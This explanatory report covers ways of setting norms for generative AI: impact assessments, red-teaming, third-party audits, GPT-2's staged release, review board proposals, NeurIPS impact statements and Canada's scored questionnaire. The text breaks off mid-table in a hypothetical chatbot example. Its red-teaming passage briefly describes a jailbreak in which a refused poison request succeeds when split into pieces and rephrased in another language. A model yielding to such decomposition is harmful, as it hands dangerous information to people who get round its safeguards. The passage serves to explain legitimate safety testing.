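# Impact assessments, outside red-teaming and third-party audits as ways to set norms for generative AI models

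## What impact assessments, red-teaming and audits are, and when a practice becomes a norm

A generative model is an AI model that produces text, images, code or other output. The organisation that trains it, the developer, cannot foresee most of its uses, because other companies (deployers) build it into their own products. Since 2019 developers, researchers and governments have proposed standard ways of checking such models, and some have tried to make checks by outsiders routine. Three tools recur in these proposals. An impact assessment is a structured written account of whom a system may affect, how badly, and what its makers will do about it. Red-teaming is a search for harmful or unwanted behaviour by people who act as adversaries or difficult users. An audit checks a system or an organisation against stated criteria and ends in a conclusion that others can rely on.

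In *Assessing AI*, a survey from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US digital-rights organisation, Bogen (2025) found that people often use these terms interchangeably. Bogen suggested asking whether an exercise is meant to inform, evaluate, communicate or change somebody's conduct. The range of proposals has widened since. In September 2026, the Center's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* listed audits of particular uses, private organisations that certify models, a single testing body, government approval before release, and assessors who work inside AI companies.

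### One model, three checks

A hypothetical company has trained a text model that answers questions, drafts letters and writes code. The company wants to sell access to the model in six weeks.

An impact assessment is mostly thinking and writing. A team lists the people the model might affect, including those who never use it, such as pupils whose essays a teacher marks with it or patients whose messages a clinic sorts with it. For each group, the team estimates how likely and how severe any harm would be, and names a precaution and someone responsible for it. Others can later compare the written assessment with what happened. It leaves out whatever the team failed to imagine, and it contains little evidence of how the model behaves unless someone also ran tests. The open-ended format is useful, but Bogen warns that it lets institutions steer an assessment away from topics that implicate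 their own products.

Red-teamers test the model itself by trying to make it fail. They might find, for example, that it refuses to explain how to make a poison but complies when the same request is split into pieces and written in another language. The company gets a list of failures with transcripts, and its engineers can start fixing them. It does not learn how often ordinary users will run into these failures, and if the testers find nothing, they may only have been unlucky or unskilled. Bogen recommends a broad group of testers with free rein in realistic situations for finding unforeseen harms, while specialists following a protocol may do better at testing a known safeguard. OpenAI's use of outside experts to red-team GPT-4 is a well-known early case.

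An auditor needs a standard to check against before starting. Suppose a company has publicly promised not to sell any model until a safety lead has approved a set of test results. The auditor reads the records, reruns a sample of the tests and interviews staff, and may find that the approval came a day after the launch. Customers can use the auditor's conclusion without seeing the confidential files. But if the promise was weak, the company can keep it and still sell a dangerous model. In *Auditing Large Language Models*, Mökander, Schuett and colleagues (2023) distinguish compliance audits, which compare conduct with a fixed standard, from risk audits, in which auditors ask open questions about what could go wrong. They argue that compliance audits alone cannot give adequate assurance for language models, for which standards had barely formed at the time.

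### Who does the checking, and what they can see

A developer's own staff can carry out impact assessments, red-teaming and audits. They know the system, and colleagues talk to them candidly, but they need managers' approval to pursue awkward questions or share the answers. The developer can also commission an outside firm. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of leading developers, describes such work as a way to confirm safety claims, add an independent method and supplement expertise. A fully independent assessor takes no money from the developer, chooses the questions and publishes the answers whether or not the developer likes them.

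"Third party" commonly means anyone who is neither the developer nor its customer, which leaves open who pays and who chooses. Some researchers call a firm with a contract a "second party", though Bogen notes that the line is hard to draw. These labels are less informative than knowing who selects the systems to examine, who controls publication, and whether the assessor hopes for more work. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) cite Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. They want fees that do not depend on the result, but add that even this may not be enough, since an auditor may still expect future work or access to depend on a favorable report. Some assessors depend less on developers. In a discussion under *Notes on axes of variation in third-party risk assessment*, a member of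 Redwood Research, an AI safety group, says that losing official relationships with developers would be a nuisance but would not threaten the group's existence.

Independence often costs an assessor access, which comes in roughly these grades:

- With public access, assessors use the product and documents that everyone has.
- With black-box access, they send the model inputs and read its outputs, sometimes across several versions or with the safety filters off.
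- With gray-box access, they also see part of the inner workings, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words.
- With white-box access, they can inspect the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and retrain it to see what it is capable of.

Access to the company is separate from access to the model. An assessor could have the model's weights but never see the minutes of the meeting that approved its release. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators had no more access than an ordinary user.

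An assessor's conclusions depend on how much access and time they have. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest, a team with black-box access and a few weeks might report that it found no evidence the model reliably helps with novel cyberattacks. It would have taken the company's statements largely on trust, and would miss abilities that take skill to draw out. At the second level, after months with gray-box access, internal records and staff interviews, auditors could say that they reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure. The upper two levels would let auditors detect hidden training runs and, at the top level, determined deception. Brundage and colleagues did not think either level was feasible yet.

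### Why a general-purpose model is harder to assess

On a podcast from Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, the researcher Elliot Jones used a chest X-ray system as an example of a narrow system that people can test against its purpose, by showing it images with known diagnoses and counting its mistakes. The invented company has no equivalent set of test cases for its text model because it does not know whether its biggest customer will be a clinic or a homework app, and a mistake that is harmless in one may be serious in the other.

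Mökander and colleagues see two ways around this. Auditors can examine properties that do not depend on how the model is used, such as whether the training data is complete and consistent. Or they can test the model on many possible uses and combine the results, which requires them to decide how much each use should count. Neither approach fully solves the problem. TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats falsehoods, has 817 questions across 38 subjects, and a model with a high score may still be unreliable in a specialised field. An older concern, which Mökander and colleagues call construct validity, is whether a score measures what it is meant to measure. People disagree about what truthfulness and fairness mean, and a developer that trains a model towards a particular score can make that score unreliable as evidence.

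People also use models in ways that nobody tested for. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of AutoGPT, a program from early 2023 that chained calls to a language model to pursue multi-step plans. People had assumed, correctly until then, that models that only output text could not do this, and no internal audit had tested for it.

### Three layers of audit

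In an early response to these difficulties, Mökander and colleagues divided auditing into three layers.

| Layer | What auditors examine | Access they need | What they produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | The developer's procedures, incentives and division of responsibility | Staff, facilities, documents and training data | A full report for managers and directors, usually confidential |
| Model | The trained model before anyone adapts it, and its training data | The model as its developer has it, without the company's internal processes | An account of abilities and limits, for the developer and for those who build on the model |
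| Application | One product that uses the model: its purpose, legality and effects | Often only inputs, outputs and public information | Findings and usage logs, with at least a public summary |

At the invented company, governance auditors would ask who has the power to delay the launch. Model auditors would measure how easily an attacker can extract personal data that the model memorised in training. Application auditors would visit the clinic and might find that receptionists never question how the model sorts the messages. Each group depends on the others. The application auditors would need the model auditors' list of known weaknesses to see whether the clinic allowed for them. The governance auditors would check whether complaints from places like the clinic reach the people who train the next version.

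An audit at only one layer leaves gaps. Model auditors can find skewed training data, but application auditors have to judge whether a particular hiring decision is unjust discrimination, because that depends on the setting and local law. Governance auditors cannot predict every way a model will behave once in use. Mökander and colleagues would require governance and model audits for all developers of language models and use application audits more selectively, since so many companies build on each model.

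They leave open who should do the auditing and suggest five candidates: private firms, a government agency, an industry body, non-profits, or an international organisation. Private firms move fast but need to stay on good terms with the companies that hire them. A national agency could be more uniform and independent, but releases would be slower and its authority abroad would be doubtful. This is a large gap, as they admit, because the quality of an audit depends on the institution behind it.

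Later work has widened the scope of audits further towards the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues include computing hardware, because an auditor who does not know how a company uses its machines may never learn of a model used only internally. They also describe an "abstraction error", in which auditors correctly assess one part of a company but draw the wrong conclusion about the whole. For example, the hypothetical developer could pass an audit of its public model while its own engineers use a version with fewer safeguards and wider permissions.

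### From one review to a cycle

If a company passes every check and three months later lets its model browse the web and send email, the audit report no longer describes the current product. ChatGPT changed in a similar way, gaining a new underlying model and then the ability to take in and produce images in under a year. Manheim and colleagues judge that an audit standard suited to the original release would have been completely inadequate by the end of 2023.

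A review cycle deals with this by repeating the review at fixed intervals or whenever something important changes. Brundage and colleagues match the interval to the speed of change. They recommend reviewing governance and safety culture in depth once or twice a year, because these change slowly. A new release or a serious incident should trigger its own review, and things that change daily, such as how the live service behaves, should be monitored automatically. They also want audit conclusions to lapse when the underlying facts change, but there is no agreement yet on how big a change has to be.

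Repetition does little good if nobody looks back at the last report. Bogen describes how the European Union's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, deals with this. Independent auditors examine the largest platforms every year, and any report that is not entirely positive must recommend improvements and set a time for making them. The next auditor can then check whether they were made. Without this step, the invented company could receive the same finding about its clinic customers every spring and do nothing about it. Manheim and colleagues note that the US Food and Drug Administration inspects pharmaceutical companies regularly and makes the results public, whereas AI audits had so far been occasional and unmonitored.

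### When a practice becomes a norm

A review cycle used by only one company, even a good one, is a habit rather than a norm. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998), a standard work in international relations, defines a norm as a "standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity". The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri splits the idea into two beliefs, which Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Norms in the Wild* calls empirical and normative expectations. People expect others to follow the rule, and they believe others think it ought to be followed. Their willingness to comply depends on both.

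That condition matters a great deal among competing developers. Outside testing costs money and may cause weeks of delay. A company might gladly accept it if its rivals did too, but skip it otherwise. Brundage and colleagues see the same danger in partial adoption, which burdens careful developers while leaving the public exposed to careless ones.

Finnemore and Sikkink describe how norms spread in three stages. First, advocates persuade a few leading states. After a tipping point, many more follow because they feel pressure to conform and want to look legitimate. Finally, people stop arguing about the norm. Women's suffrage took more than eighty years, from 1848 to 1930, to reach twenty states, and then about forty-eight more adopted it in the next twenty years. Many proposed norms never reach the tipping point. The theory is about states, so applying it to the handful of companies that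 train frontier models (the most capable of their time) requires some caution, because one holdout among them may matter more than any country did to the spread of suffrage.

Their advice to recognise a norm by looking for people justifying themselves carries over more easily. When the United States explained why it had to keep using land mines in South Korea, it showed that it recognised an emerging norm against them. Similarly, if a developer skips outside testing and feels obliged to publish a reason, that is evidence of a norm. There is probably no norm if nobody even asks for a reason.

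Voluntary commitments can start the process by which a practice becomes a norm, but they can also stall it. *Beyond Training* (2026) concludes that they create a minimum standard that binds only those who sign. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of empirical studies, cites research on organisations that turned voluntary guidelines into mandatory checklists and internal audits. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) raises the opposite possibility, that developers loosen their safety policies a little with each revision until the looser version seems normal. The paper draws on accidents in other industries and does not show that this has happened in AI, but it gives a reason to compare successive versions of a policy.

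Four questions follow for anyone judging whether an attempt to establish one of these practices has worked.

1. **Has anyone written down the expected conduct?** "We test responsibly" gives a critic nothing to point to. A text that states who tests what, with which access and by when makes a breach visible.
2. **Do others adopt it?** One developer's example may start a norm. Adoption by rivals, above all by those who gain most from holding out, is the better sign that it is spreading.
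3. **Does anything follow when a developer skips it?** The consequence might be a fine, a lost contract or public criticism. An awkward public explanation counts for something as well.
4. **Do findings change a model or its release?** Finnemore and Sikkink keep the existence of a norm separate from its effect on behaviour, and the distinction is needed here. Every developer could commission a yearly audit, and be ashamed to miss one, without any of them ever fixing a fault or delaying a launch because of what the auditors found.

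## GPT-2's staged release and the proposal for a review board

On 14 February 2019 the research laboratory OpenAI announced a text model called GPT-2 but declined to publish it in full. OpenAI had trained it on eight million web pages to predict the next word, and it could continue a prompt for a page or more in mostly coherent English. Researchers in the field normally published trained models with their papers. OpenAI explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that people might use GPT-2 to write misleading news articles, impersonate others, or mass-produce abuse and spam. It released a much smaller version instead, calling this an experiment and saying it was "not sure that it is the right decision today".

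Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* (2019) reported that OpenAI wanted its GPT-2 experiment to establish a new norm, under which researchers would continue potentially dangerous work but withhold some of the results. Axios knew of no earlier case in which a major research group had kept AI work secret for safety reasons.

### Four releases in nine months

GPT-2 came in four sizes, measured in parameters, the numbers a model adjusts during training. The larger versions wrote more coherent text, so OpenAI released the smallest first and used the time between releases to look for misuse and study the versions it was still withholding. In February it had promised only a public discussion in six months, and it didn't describe the plan as "staged release" until May.

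| Date in 2019 | Parameters | What came with the model |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | A technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes and a simple detector of machine-written text |
| 20 August | 774 million | A report on social impacts and a template agreement for sharing models |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector and an updated report |

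(OpenAI's first announcement gave slightly lower counts for the smaller models.)

Between releases, OpenAI's staff monitored websites and forums where people had previously organised disinformation or hate campaigns. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, divided possible abusers into amateurs, competent programmers, and well-funded groups such as state-backed ones. They saw people discussing misuse, mostly after the press coverage in February, but found nobody writing the code for it. They admitted that this monitoring would probably miss the well-funded groups, which had the most means and motive, so the reassuring result mainly applied to the people least able to do damage.

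### What the outside partners found

OpenAI also gave four research institutions access to the larger versions. Cornell University studied whether readers believed GPT-2's news stories, and a centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at what extremists could do with the model. The University of Oregon worked on tests for bias. The University of Texas at Austin examined whether software could still recognise GPT-2's text after the model had been fine-tuned, or trained further on a particular kind of writing.

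The terms gave OpenAI a good deal of control. According to Solaiman and colleagues' published summary, a partner had to report on its research every four weeks and show OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it to a publisher. The partner also needed OpenAI's written approval to publish, which OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds. The partners had far better access than other outsiders, but they lacked the freedom to publish that full independence requires.

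Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain of Politiwatch ran a survey in which 200 people per GPT-2 model size each read one generated story about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. The researchers used a script to remove stray advertisements and similar text, but did not select the best stories. Readers rated how believable, accurate and clear their story was, and the researchers combined the ratings into a score out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The last two scores did not differ significantly. Many readers who spotted errors explained them away because the story seemed plausible overall.

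The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned four copies of GPT-2, one each on white-supremacist, jihadist, Marxist-Leninist and anarchist texts. They had each copy complete the phrase "The greatest danger facing the world today is" and collected about 50 outputs from each. The copies quickly picked up the vocabulary of their sources and mostly kept to the intended ideology. Grover, a detector from another group, flagged a far smaller share of these texts as machine-written than of ordinary GPT-2 output. But it almost never flagged human writing, so even one or two flagged posts in a hundred could justify suspicion of a particular network.

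Solaiman and colleagues' final report included results from Cornell and Middlebury, but the work at Oregon and Texas was not yet finished. OpenAI's staff also tested for bias. They found, for instance, that GPT-2 tended to portray criminals as male, and they published a warning about such biases alongside the model.

### The case for releasing everything

In November OpenAI gave several reasons for releasing the full model. Based on the Cornell scores, it thought the model was probably only slightly more convincing than the version already public, and it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It expected the published weights to help researchers build detectors, and it wanted to give other developers an example of a complete staged release. Solaiman and colleagues added that secrecy offered little protection by then, because motivated people could replicate the model from what was already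 public.

The argument from the Cornell scores compares the full model with one that OpenAI had released in August, so it does little to show whether either was safe. A developer could use the same argument to justify a long series of releases, each only a little more capable than the last. OpenAI had drawn nearly the opposite lesson from earlier Cornell work in August, when it said that such results made it more cautious. In that work, 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles.

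The detection results did not clearly favour release either. In August, OpenAI had estimated that a practical detector might need to be at least 99.9% accurate. Its best detector in November was about 95% accurate, and OpenAI acknowledged that publishing it would also help people evade it. The Middlebury study had also demonstrated a form of misuse. OpenAI had said that a partner's findings might change its plans, so outside research could have changed the decision, but there is no sign that any finding did.

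### What critics said in 2019

Many researchers thought OpenAI wanted publicity. VentureBeat reported that François Chollet, who created the Keras programming library, was among those who called the announcement a fear-mongering publicity stunt. OpenAI added to the suspicion by letting journalists try the full model before academics could. EFF, a US digital-rights group, complained about this and pointed to the headlines that followed, including "Brace for the robot apocalypse".

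EFF also found the evidence of danger weak. OpenAI had published a list of possible harms without anything like a rigorous risk assessment. It had borrowed the term "responsible disclosure" from computer security, where a researcher keeps a flaw secret until the software's maker has fixed it. But nobody can issue a fix for convincing fake news, and OpenAI had set no date for disclosure. EFF wanted academics to get the full model and OpenAI to consult more widely before making such a decision again.

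Hugh Zhang, editor of The Gradient, argued in the magazine's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* that openness was itself a defence. People had learned to distrust photographs because they knew about Photoshop, he argued, and they could learn to distrust text too. Withholding models would also make it harder to check extraordinary claims. Zhang considered GPT-2's samples too incoherent to be of direct use to a malicious person, citing a story in which unicorns named for their single horn have four. He later added a correction that weakened this point, saying that he had linked to the wrong set of raw samples and that the right ones were much closer to the samples OpenAI had showcased.

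Anima Anandkumar, who directed machine-learning research at the chipmaker Nvidia, said OpenAI's policy would hurt students and researchers with few resources while barely slowing malicious groups. She made the criticism in a live discussion with OpenAI's researchers on the programme This Week in ML and AI, VentureBeat reported. Sam Bowman of New York University told Axios that the policy was a "worst-of-both-worlds compromise", slowing research without a lasting gain in safety.

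In its February announcement, OpenAI conceded that some groups could reproduce GPT-2 and argued only that there would be fewer such groups at first, which left time for a discussion. Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage, two of its researchers, said they were being cautious because they were not confident that good uses would outweigh bad ones. Their colleague Dario Amodei gave Twitter and Facebook as examples of what happens when designers do not think about a product's effects on society.

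*OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, an article in The Gradient by Stanford student Eric Zelikman, may make the best case for OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2. Zelikman expected a copy to be online within months whatever OpenAI did, but still thought the decision was worthwhile because the field needed to practise on a model with limited stakes before a more dangerous one arrived.

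During the year, OpenAI met some of these objections by setting out a plan, bringing in academic partners and publishing a much fuller analysis. The dispute about the danger remained unsettled. There was little visible misuse over nine months, which fits the critics' view that OpenAI had exaggerated, but OpenAI withheld its best model throughout that time. A Lawfare article credited OpenAI with modelling one approach to responsible publication but criticized it for concentrating too narrowly on deliberate misuse and bias.

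### Who followed OpenAI's example

A staged release sets a norm only if other groups follow it, and there is unusually good evidence on whether they did after GPT-2. Shevlane drew on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community for *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford doctoral thesis, and judged the staged release a partial success. A malicious person would have had to wait roughly four to seven months to download a model comparable to the full GPT-2, and several groups deliberately held back their own models.

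Hugging Face, a company with a public commitment to open-source AI, said it would not release a larger model until OpenAI did. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, also followed OpenAI's schedule, although it thought the risk of fake news was overstated. It said its reason was respect for colleagues who had thought hard about the issue. AI21's decision is better evidence of an emerging norm than agreement would have been, because the company followed a rule it considered unnecessary and felt it should explain itself.

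The group behind Grover, at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, was more ambivalent. Grover could both generate and detect fake news, and the group initially kept the largest generator from the public. But they gave it to researchers who emailed to ask, after doing little more than searching the web for the person's name. They made it public in September, before OpenAI had finished releasing GPT-2.

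In June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced a replica of the full GPT-2 and a plan to publish it. OpenAI's policy staff arranged a call and explained how propagandists might use such a model, which swayed Leahy somewhat. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group concerned with the risks of superintelligent AI, then argued that the model would probably do little harm, but that AI researchers needed to get used to letting one another take their time with releases. Leahy immediately decided against publishing, not wanting to be remembered as the person who broke the norm. Leahy explained in *Addendum* that the replica turned out to be much worse than the original. On one test of word prediction, where lower scores are better, it scored 109 and GPT-2 scored 8.6. Leahy doubted that it was even as dangerous as the small model OpenAI had already published.

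OpenAI could not talk to everyone who might replicate GPT-2. On 22 August, two days after OpenAI wrote that no model of the full size was public, two graduate students at Brown University released one. They had not consulted OpenAI's policy team, though they had emailed some of GPT-2's creators for technical advice and got no answer. Google's cloud-computing programme had given free computing time to the students and to Leahy, who estimated that his was worth about $43,000. Shevlane thinks Google had a commercial interest in showing that its chips were good for training such models. Developers trying to coordinate therefore had to contend with suppliers who gained from replication. Someone at OpenAI told Shevlane that the spread of similar models contributed to the decision to release the full GPT-2.

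### The Partnership on AI's questions

OpenAI had also looked for a forum where the whole field could discuss publication. In March 2019 it hosted a dinner with the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies and civil-society groups. The guests could not agree on whether companies should check papers for malicious uses before publishing them. That summer the Partnership began a project on publication norms, and its staff drew up questions for researchers to ask themselves, such as what would have gone wrong if they regretted the publication a year later.

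The software company Salesforce used these questions in September 2019, before publishing a text model slightly larger than GPT-2. Salesforce wrote in its paper that experts at the Partnership had reviewed the release beforehand and that this brought in values from across society. But Shevlane found that the Partnership's staff had signed confidentiality agreements, had not consulted its member organisations, and did not see it as their role to say whether Salesforce should publish. Salesforce answered the questions privately and would not show Shevlane the answers. The process was closer to an informal consultation than to a review that could have delayed the model.

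In 2021 the Partnership published recommendations based on the project. It asked researchers to write about possible harms in their papers, laboratories to consider harms earlier in a project, and conferences to consider harms during peer review, as the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had begun to do with its impact statements. In 2023 it added guidance on deployment, which recommended different precautions depending on how capable a model is and how its developer releases it. Developers could consult this guidance to see what others might expect of them, but they did not have to follow it.

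### A board to review access

By 2022 developers had adopted different release policies. OpenAI let the public use its newer model, GPT-3, through an API, an interface for sending text to a model that runs on the company's own machines. Meta and a group called EleutherAI favoured broadly open release, while Google had published only papers about its largest models. In May 2022 Liang, Bommasani and two other Stanford researchers proposed a way for the field to make release decisions together, in *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms for the Release of Foundation Models*. They were more concerned with who should choose the release policy than with which policy was right. They thought it was dangerous to leave the choice to each developer, because a single careless release could harm everyone.

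The proposed review board would include members from universities, companies and civil society. Developers would sit on it but not dominate it. Although the board was meant to govern releases, outside researchers would submit the proposals. The process would have five steps.

1. A developer announces which models it can share and what research on them it considers most urgent.
2. A researcher sends in two or three pages on the purpose of a study, the access and computing power it needs, and how to manage its ethical and security risks.
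3. At least three board members, one of them from the developer, review the proposal. They weigh its scientific merit, its importance (studies of safety or bias might get priority) and the strength of its ethics statement. They can put questions to the researcher and negotiate over the access.
4. The board recommends approving, rejecting or deferring the proposal, and the developer makes the final decision.
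5. If the developer approves, it gives the researcher the agreed access.

The board's decisions would gradually form norms, somewhat as court judgments form case law. Suppose a university group asks for a model's weights to test whether it repeats personal data from its training. The board might decide that API access is enough. After several similar cases, everyone would know roughly what access such a study gets, without anyone having to write a general rule in advance. Liang and colleagues thought it much easier to judge the benefits and risks for one researcher, one model and one purpose at a time. They also wanted releases to widen in stages, with the general public getting access only after some time had passed and the model had met a safety standard.

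A developer that took part would get advice from people it trusted, help from outside researchers, and relief from having to set its own standards alone. It would also still make the final decision. The only real sanction for going against a recommendation would be that the community would know, but Liang and colleagues expected the reviewers' discussion to sometimes change a developer's mind.

That may not be enough. Liang and colleagues themselves observed that companies underinvest in responsible AI because they have strong incentives to move fast, and companies would remain free to ignore the board. The design also suited only developers that granted access selectively. A developer that published its weights for everyone would have no applications to review, and one that shared nothing would never issue a call for proposals. The board's remit also excluded releases to customers, so it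 could not have stopped a risky product.

No such board appears to have been set up. Nine months after the proposal, *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) credited it with making space for discussion but found that the field still had no standards body and no one responsible for convening one.

### The joint principles and a scale of release

In June 2022, a few weeks after the Stanford proposal, Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs, which all sold access to language models, published joint principles. The companies said that providers should prohibit misuse and enforce the prohibition, reduce unintentional harm by evaluating their models and documenting weaknesses, and work with a broad range of people. Agreement among competitors has some value, but the principles were mostly about running a commercial service, where a company can filter outputs and cut off a customer. They did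 not require an outsider to examine a model before its release.

Solaiman, who had led OpenAI's report on GPT-2 and later moved to Hugging Face, tried to give the debate a better vocabulary. "Open" and "closed" were too crude for what developers were actually doing. Solaiman laid out six options:

- **Fully closed:** outsiders cannot use any part of the system, as with Google's image generator Imagen.
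- **Staged:** the developer widens access over time, as with GPT-2.
- **Hosted:** people use the model through a simple interface on the developer's servers, as with the image generator Midjourney.
- **API:** outsiders can build on the model or study it more systematically, but the developer can still monitor them, as with GPT-3.
- **Downloadable:** people can run the model themselves but may not get everything behind it, such as the training data.
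- **Fully open:** the model, data and code are all public, as with BLOOM, a multilingual model from an international group of more than a thousand researchers.

With options further down this list, outside auditors can learn more about a model, but its developer can do less about misuse. The scale makes this tradeoff clear but does not determine which option a developer should choose.

Solaiman also used the scale to examine how releases had changed since 2019. Language models had generally been open until GPT-2, and afterwards developers limited access more often, especially large companies with powerful models. This may be partly because of concern about risk, and partly because large companies were now building most of these models and had commercial reasons to keep them private. Holding models back became much more common than the rest of OpenAI's experiment, in which outsiders studied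 a model between announced steps towards full release.

### Stable Diffusion and open weights in 2026

Stability AI also began with a staged release of Stable Diffusion, its 2022 image generator. It let people use the model on its servers and planned to publish the weights later, but someone leaked them after 12 days. Solaiman notes that serious research on a model's social effects takes at least weeks and sometimes years, so outside findings had little time to influence the decision. Stability AI could not recall the copies once they were circulating, and neither the Partnership's recommendations nor the three companies' principles offered a remedy. A staged release evidently depends on keeping the weights secure until the developer chooses to publish them.

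Three years after trying to make caution a norm with GPT-2, OpenAI was considering open release as a way to hold off competitors. In October 2022 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told its board by email that OpenAI should soon release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run at home, and should do so before Stability AI or someone else did. Altman wrote that this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new projects to get funding. The email came out in the lawsuit Musk v. Altman, and Willison (2026) quoted the passage, which does not mention misuse.

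OpenAI did not publish another open-weight language model until gpt-oss in August 2025. Before that release, it trained versions of the model to be as dangerous as it could make them in biology and hacking, and asked outside experts to review the method. But open-weight developers in 2026 do not seem to share any such practice. Where no law or code applies, each developer decides whether outsiders see a model before the public does. If a developer uploads the weights without outside review, testers can then examine the model more deeply than an API would allow, but too late for their findings to prevent its release.

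## Written impact assessments at NeurIPS, in Canada and for generative models

OpenAI wrote voluntarily about GPT-2's social effects. In 2020 the NeurIPS conference organisers began requiring every author to write a shorter assessment of this kind. At about the same time, Canada's federal government was introducing a much longer questionnaire for departments that automate decisions. Both rules leave the assessment to the people responsible for the work, and both have produced public documents that outsiders can check.

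### One year of impact statements

The NeurIPS organisers told authors to discuss the positive and negative consequences of their work in a separate section, which did not count towards the page limit. For very theoretical papers, authors could write that a statement was not applicable. Technical reviewers could refer a worrying paper to a team of ethics experts. Authors had little other official guidance, as Nanayakkara and colleagues describe in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021). There was confusion about how the statements would be judged, and authors would have liked examples to follow.

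In *AI Ethics Statements*, Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. They generously counted anything over 60 words as an attempt and read the 361 shorter statements. By this measure, 185 papers, or 10%, had opted out. The rate was 25% in theory and 24% in optimization, but 2% in applications. So three-quarters of the theory papers included a statement, though their authors could probably have skipped it.

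Most of the statements were brief, with an average length of 169 words and a median of 138. The longest, in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, was 4,337 words and discussed misuse, fairness and energy use in detail. OpenAI had already published a long report of this kind for GPT-2, so the new rule may have had little influence on the GPT-3 statement. Ashurst and colleagues also cite a survey of NeurIPS authors, in which the vast majority had spent less than two hours on their statement and just under half had spent less than one. Only 16% had sought outside help.

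Authors wrote more about benefits than harms. Words meaning "positive" appeared 4.6 times in the average statement and words meaning "negative" 3.6 times. Ashurst and colleagues call this a crude measure, because an author who mentions a medical use probably intends it as a benefit without saying so. But Nanayakkara and colleagues read 300 of the statements closely and noticed the same tendency. Some authors left out harms, and others said there were none. Bias was a theme in 24% of that sample, privacy in 19%, the environment in 10% and labour in 6%.

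The rule lasted one year. After reviewing a survey of authors, views expressed at a workshop and similar efforts in other fields, the organisers of the 2021 conference concluded that authors wanted more guidance and more flexibility. They replaced the separate section with a checklist on responsible research, which included the question "Did you discuss any potential negative societal impacts of your work?" Authors could now put the discussion anywhere in the paper. That might encourage them to treat possible harms as part of the research, but the discussion now counted towards the page limit. The organisers allowed one extra page for this and other new requirements, but authors could fill it with technical material instead. The change also made it harder for outsiders to find and compare the discussions.

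Ashurst and colleagues consider one year too short to judge impact statements, and they attribute much of the statements' weakness to incentives. Authors had to write a statement, but nobody required it to be good. The statements show that a conference can get almost every author to write a paragraph at short notice, but they are much weaker evidence that writing it changed anyone's research.

### Canada's scored questionnaire

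Under rules from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which oversees how federal departments are run, departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment for any system that makes or supports an administrative decision, such as whether somebody receives a benefit. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* includes systems that only assist an officer who makes the final decision. A department's answers to the assessment help determine what it has to do next.

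Officials fill in the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into use, to check that their answers match what they built. They must publish the final version in English and French, and review it on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or uses change.

The May 2026 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about what the department is doing to reduce it. The risk questions are worth up to 169 points, almost two-thirds of which concern the system's data and its possible impact on people, including their rights, dignity, health and income. Officials also record how long the effects of a decision would last and whether anyone could reverse it.

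The mitigation questions, worth up to 77 points, cover topics such as consultation, privacy and how to appeal a decision. If a department scores at least 80% on them, it takes 15% off its risk score. The resulting percentage puts the system in one of four levels.

| Level | Percentage | Approximate points out of 169 | Expected impact | Peer review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | up to 42 | Little or none | Not required |
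| II | 26–50% | 43–84 | Moderate | Required |
| III | 51–75% | 85–126 | High | Required |
| IV | 76–100% | 127–169 | Very high | Required |

At every level, departments must consult their lawyers before developing the system, test and monitor its results, and give people a way to challenge a decision. Other requirements, including those for human involvement in decisions and for peer review, become stricter at higher levels.

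Under the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, the department contacts and selects the reviewers itself. They may come from government, universities, civil-society organisations or private vendors. The review therefore brings in some outside expertise but is not fully independent.

Level I systems have far fewer requirements. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* show a risk score of 30, which is Level I, for a machine-learning system that helps manage employment-insurance work. The department did not have to arrange a peer review, notify clients, or carry out the government's standard analysis of how a policy affects people of different genders and backgrounds.

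### Scoring a benefits chatbot

Suppose a department wants to add a chatbot to its benefits service, using a language model from an outside company. The chatbot talks to applicants about their circumstances and drafts an opinion on whether they qualify, which an officer accepts or rejects. The system is in scope because it supports a decision. A chatbot that only gave out opening hours would probably be out of scope.

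The scores in the last column are invented.

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 8 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 10 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 26 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 30 |
| **Total** | **65** | **169** | **90** |

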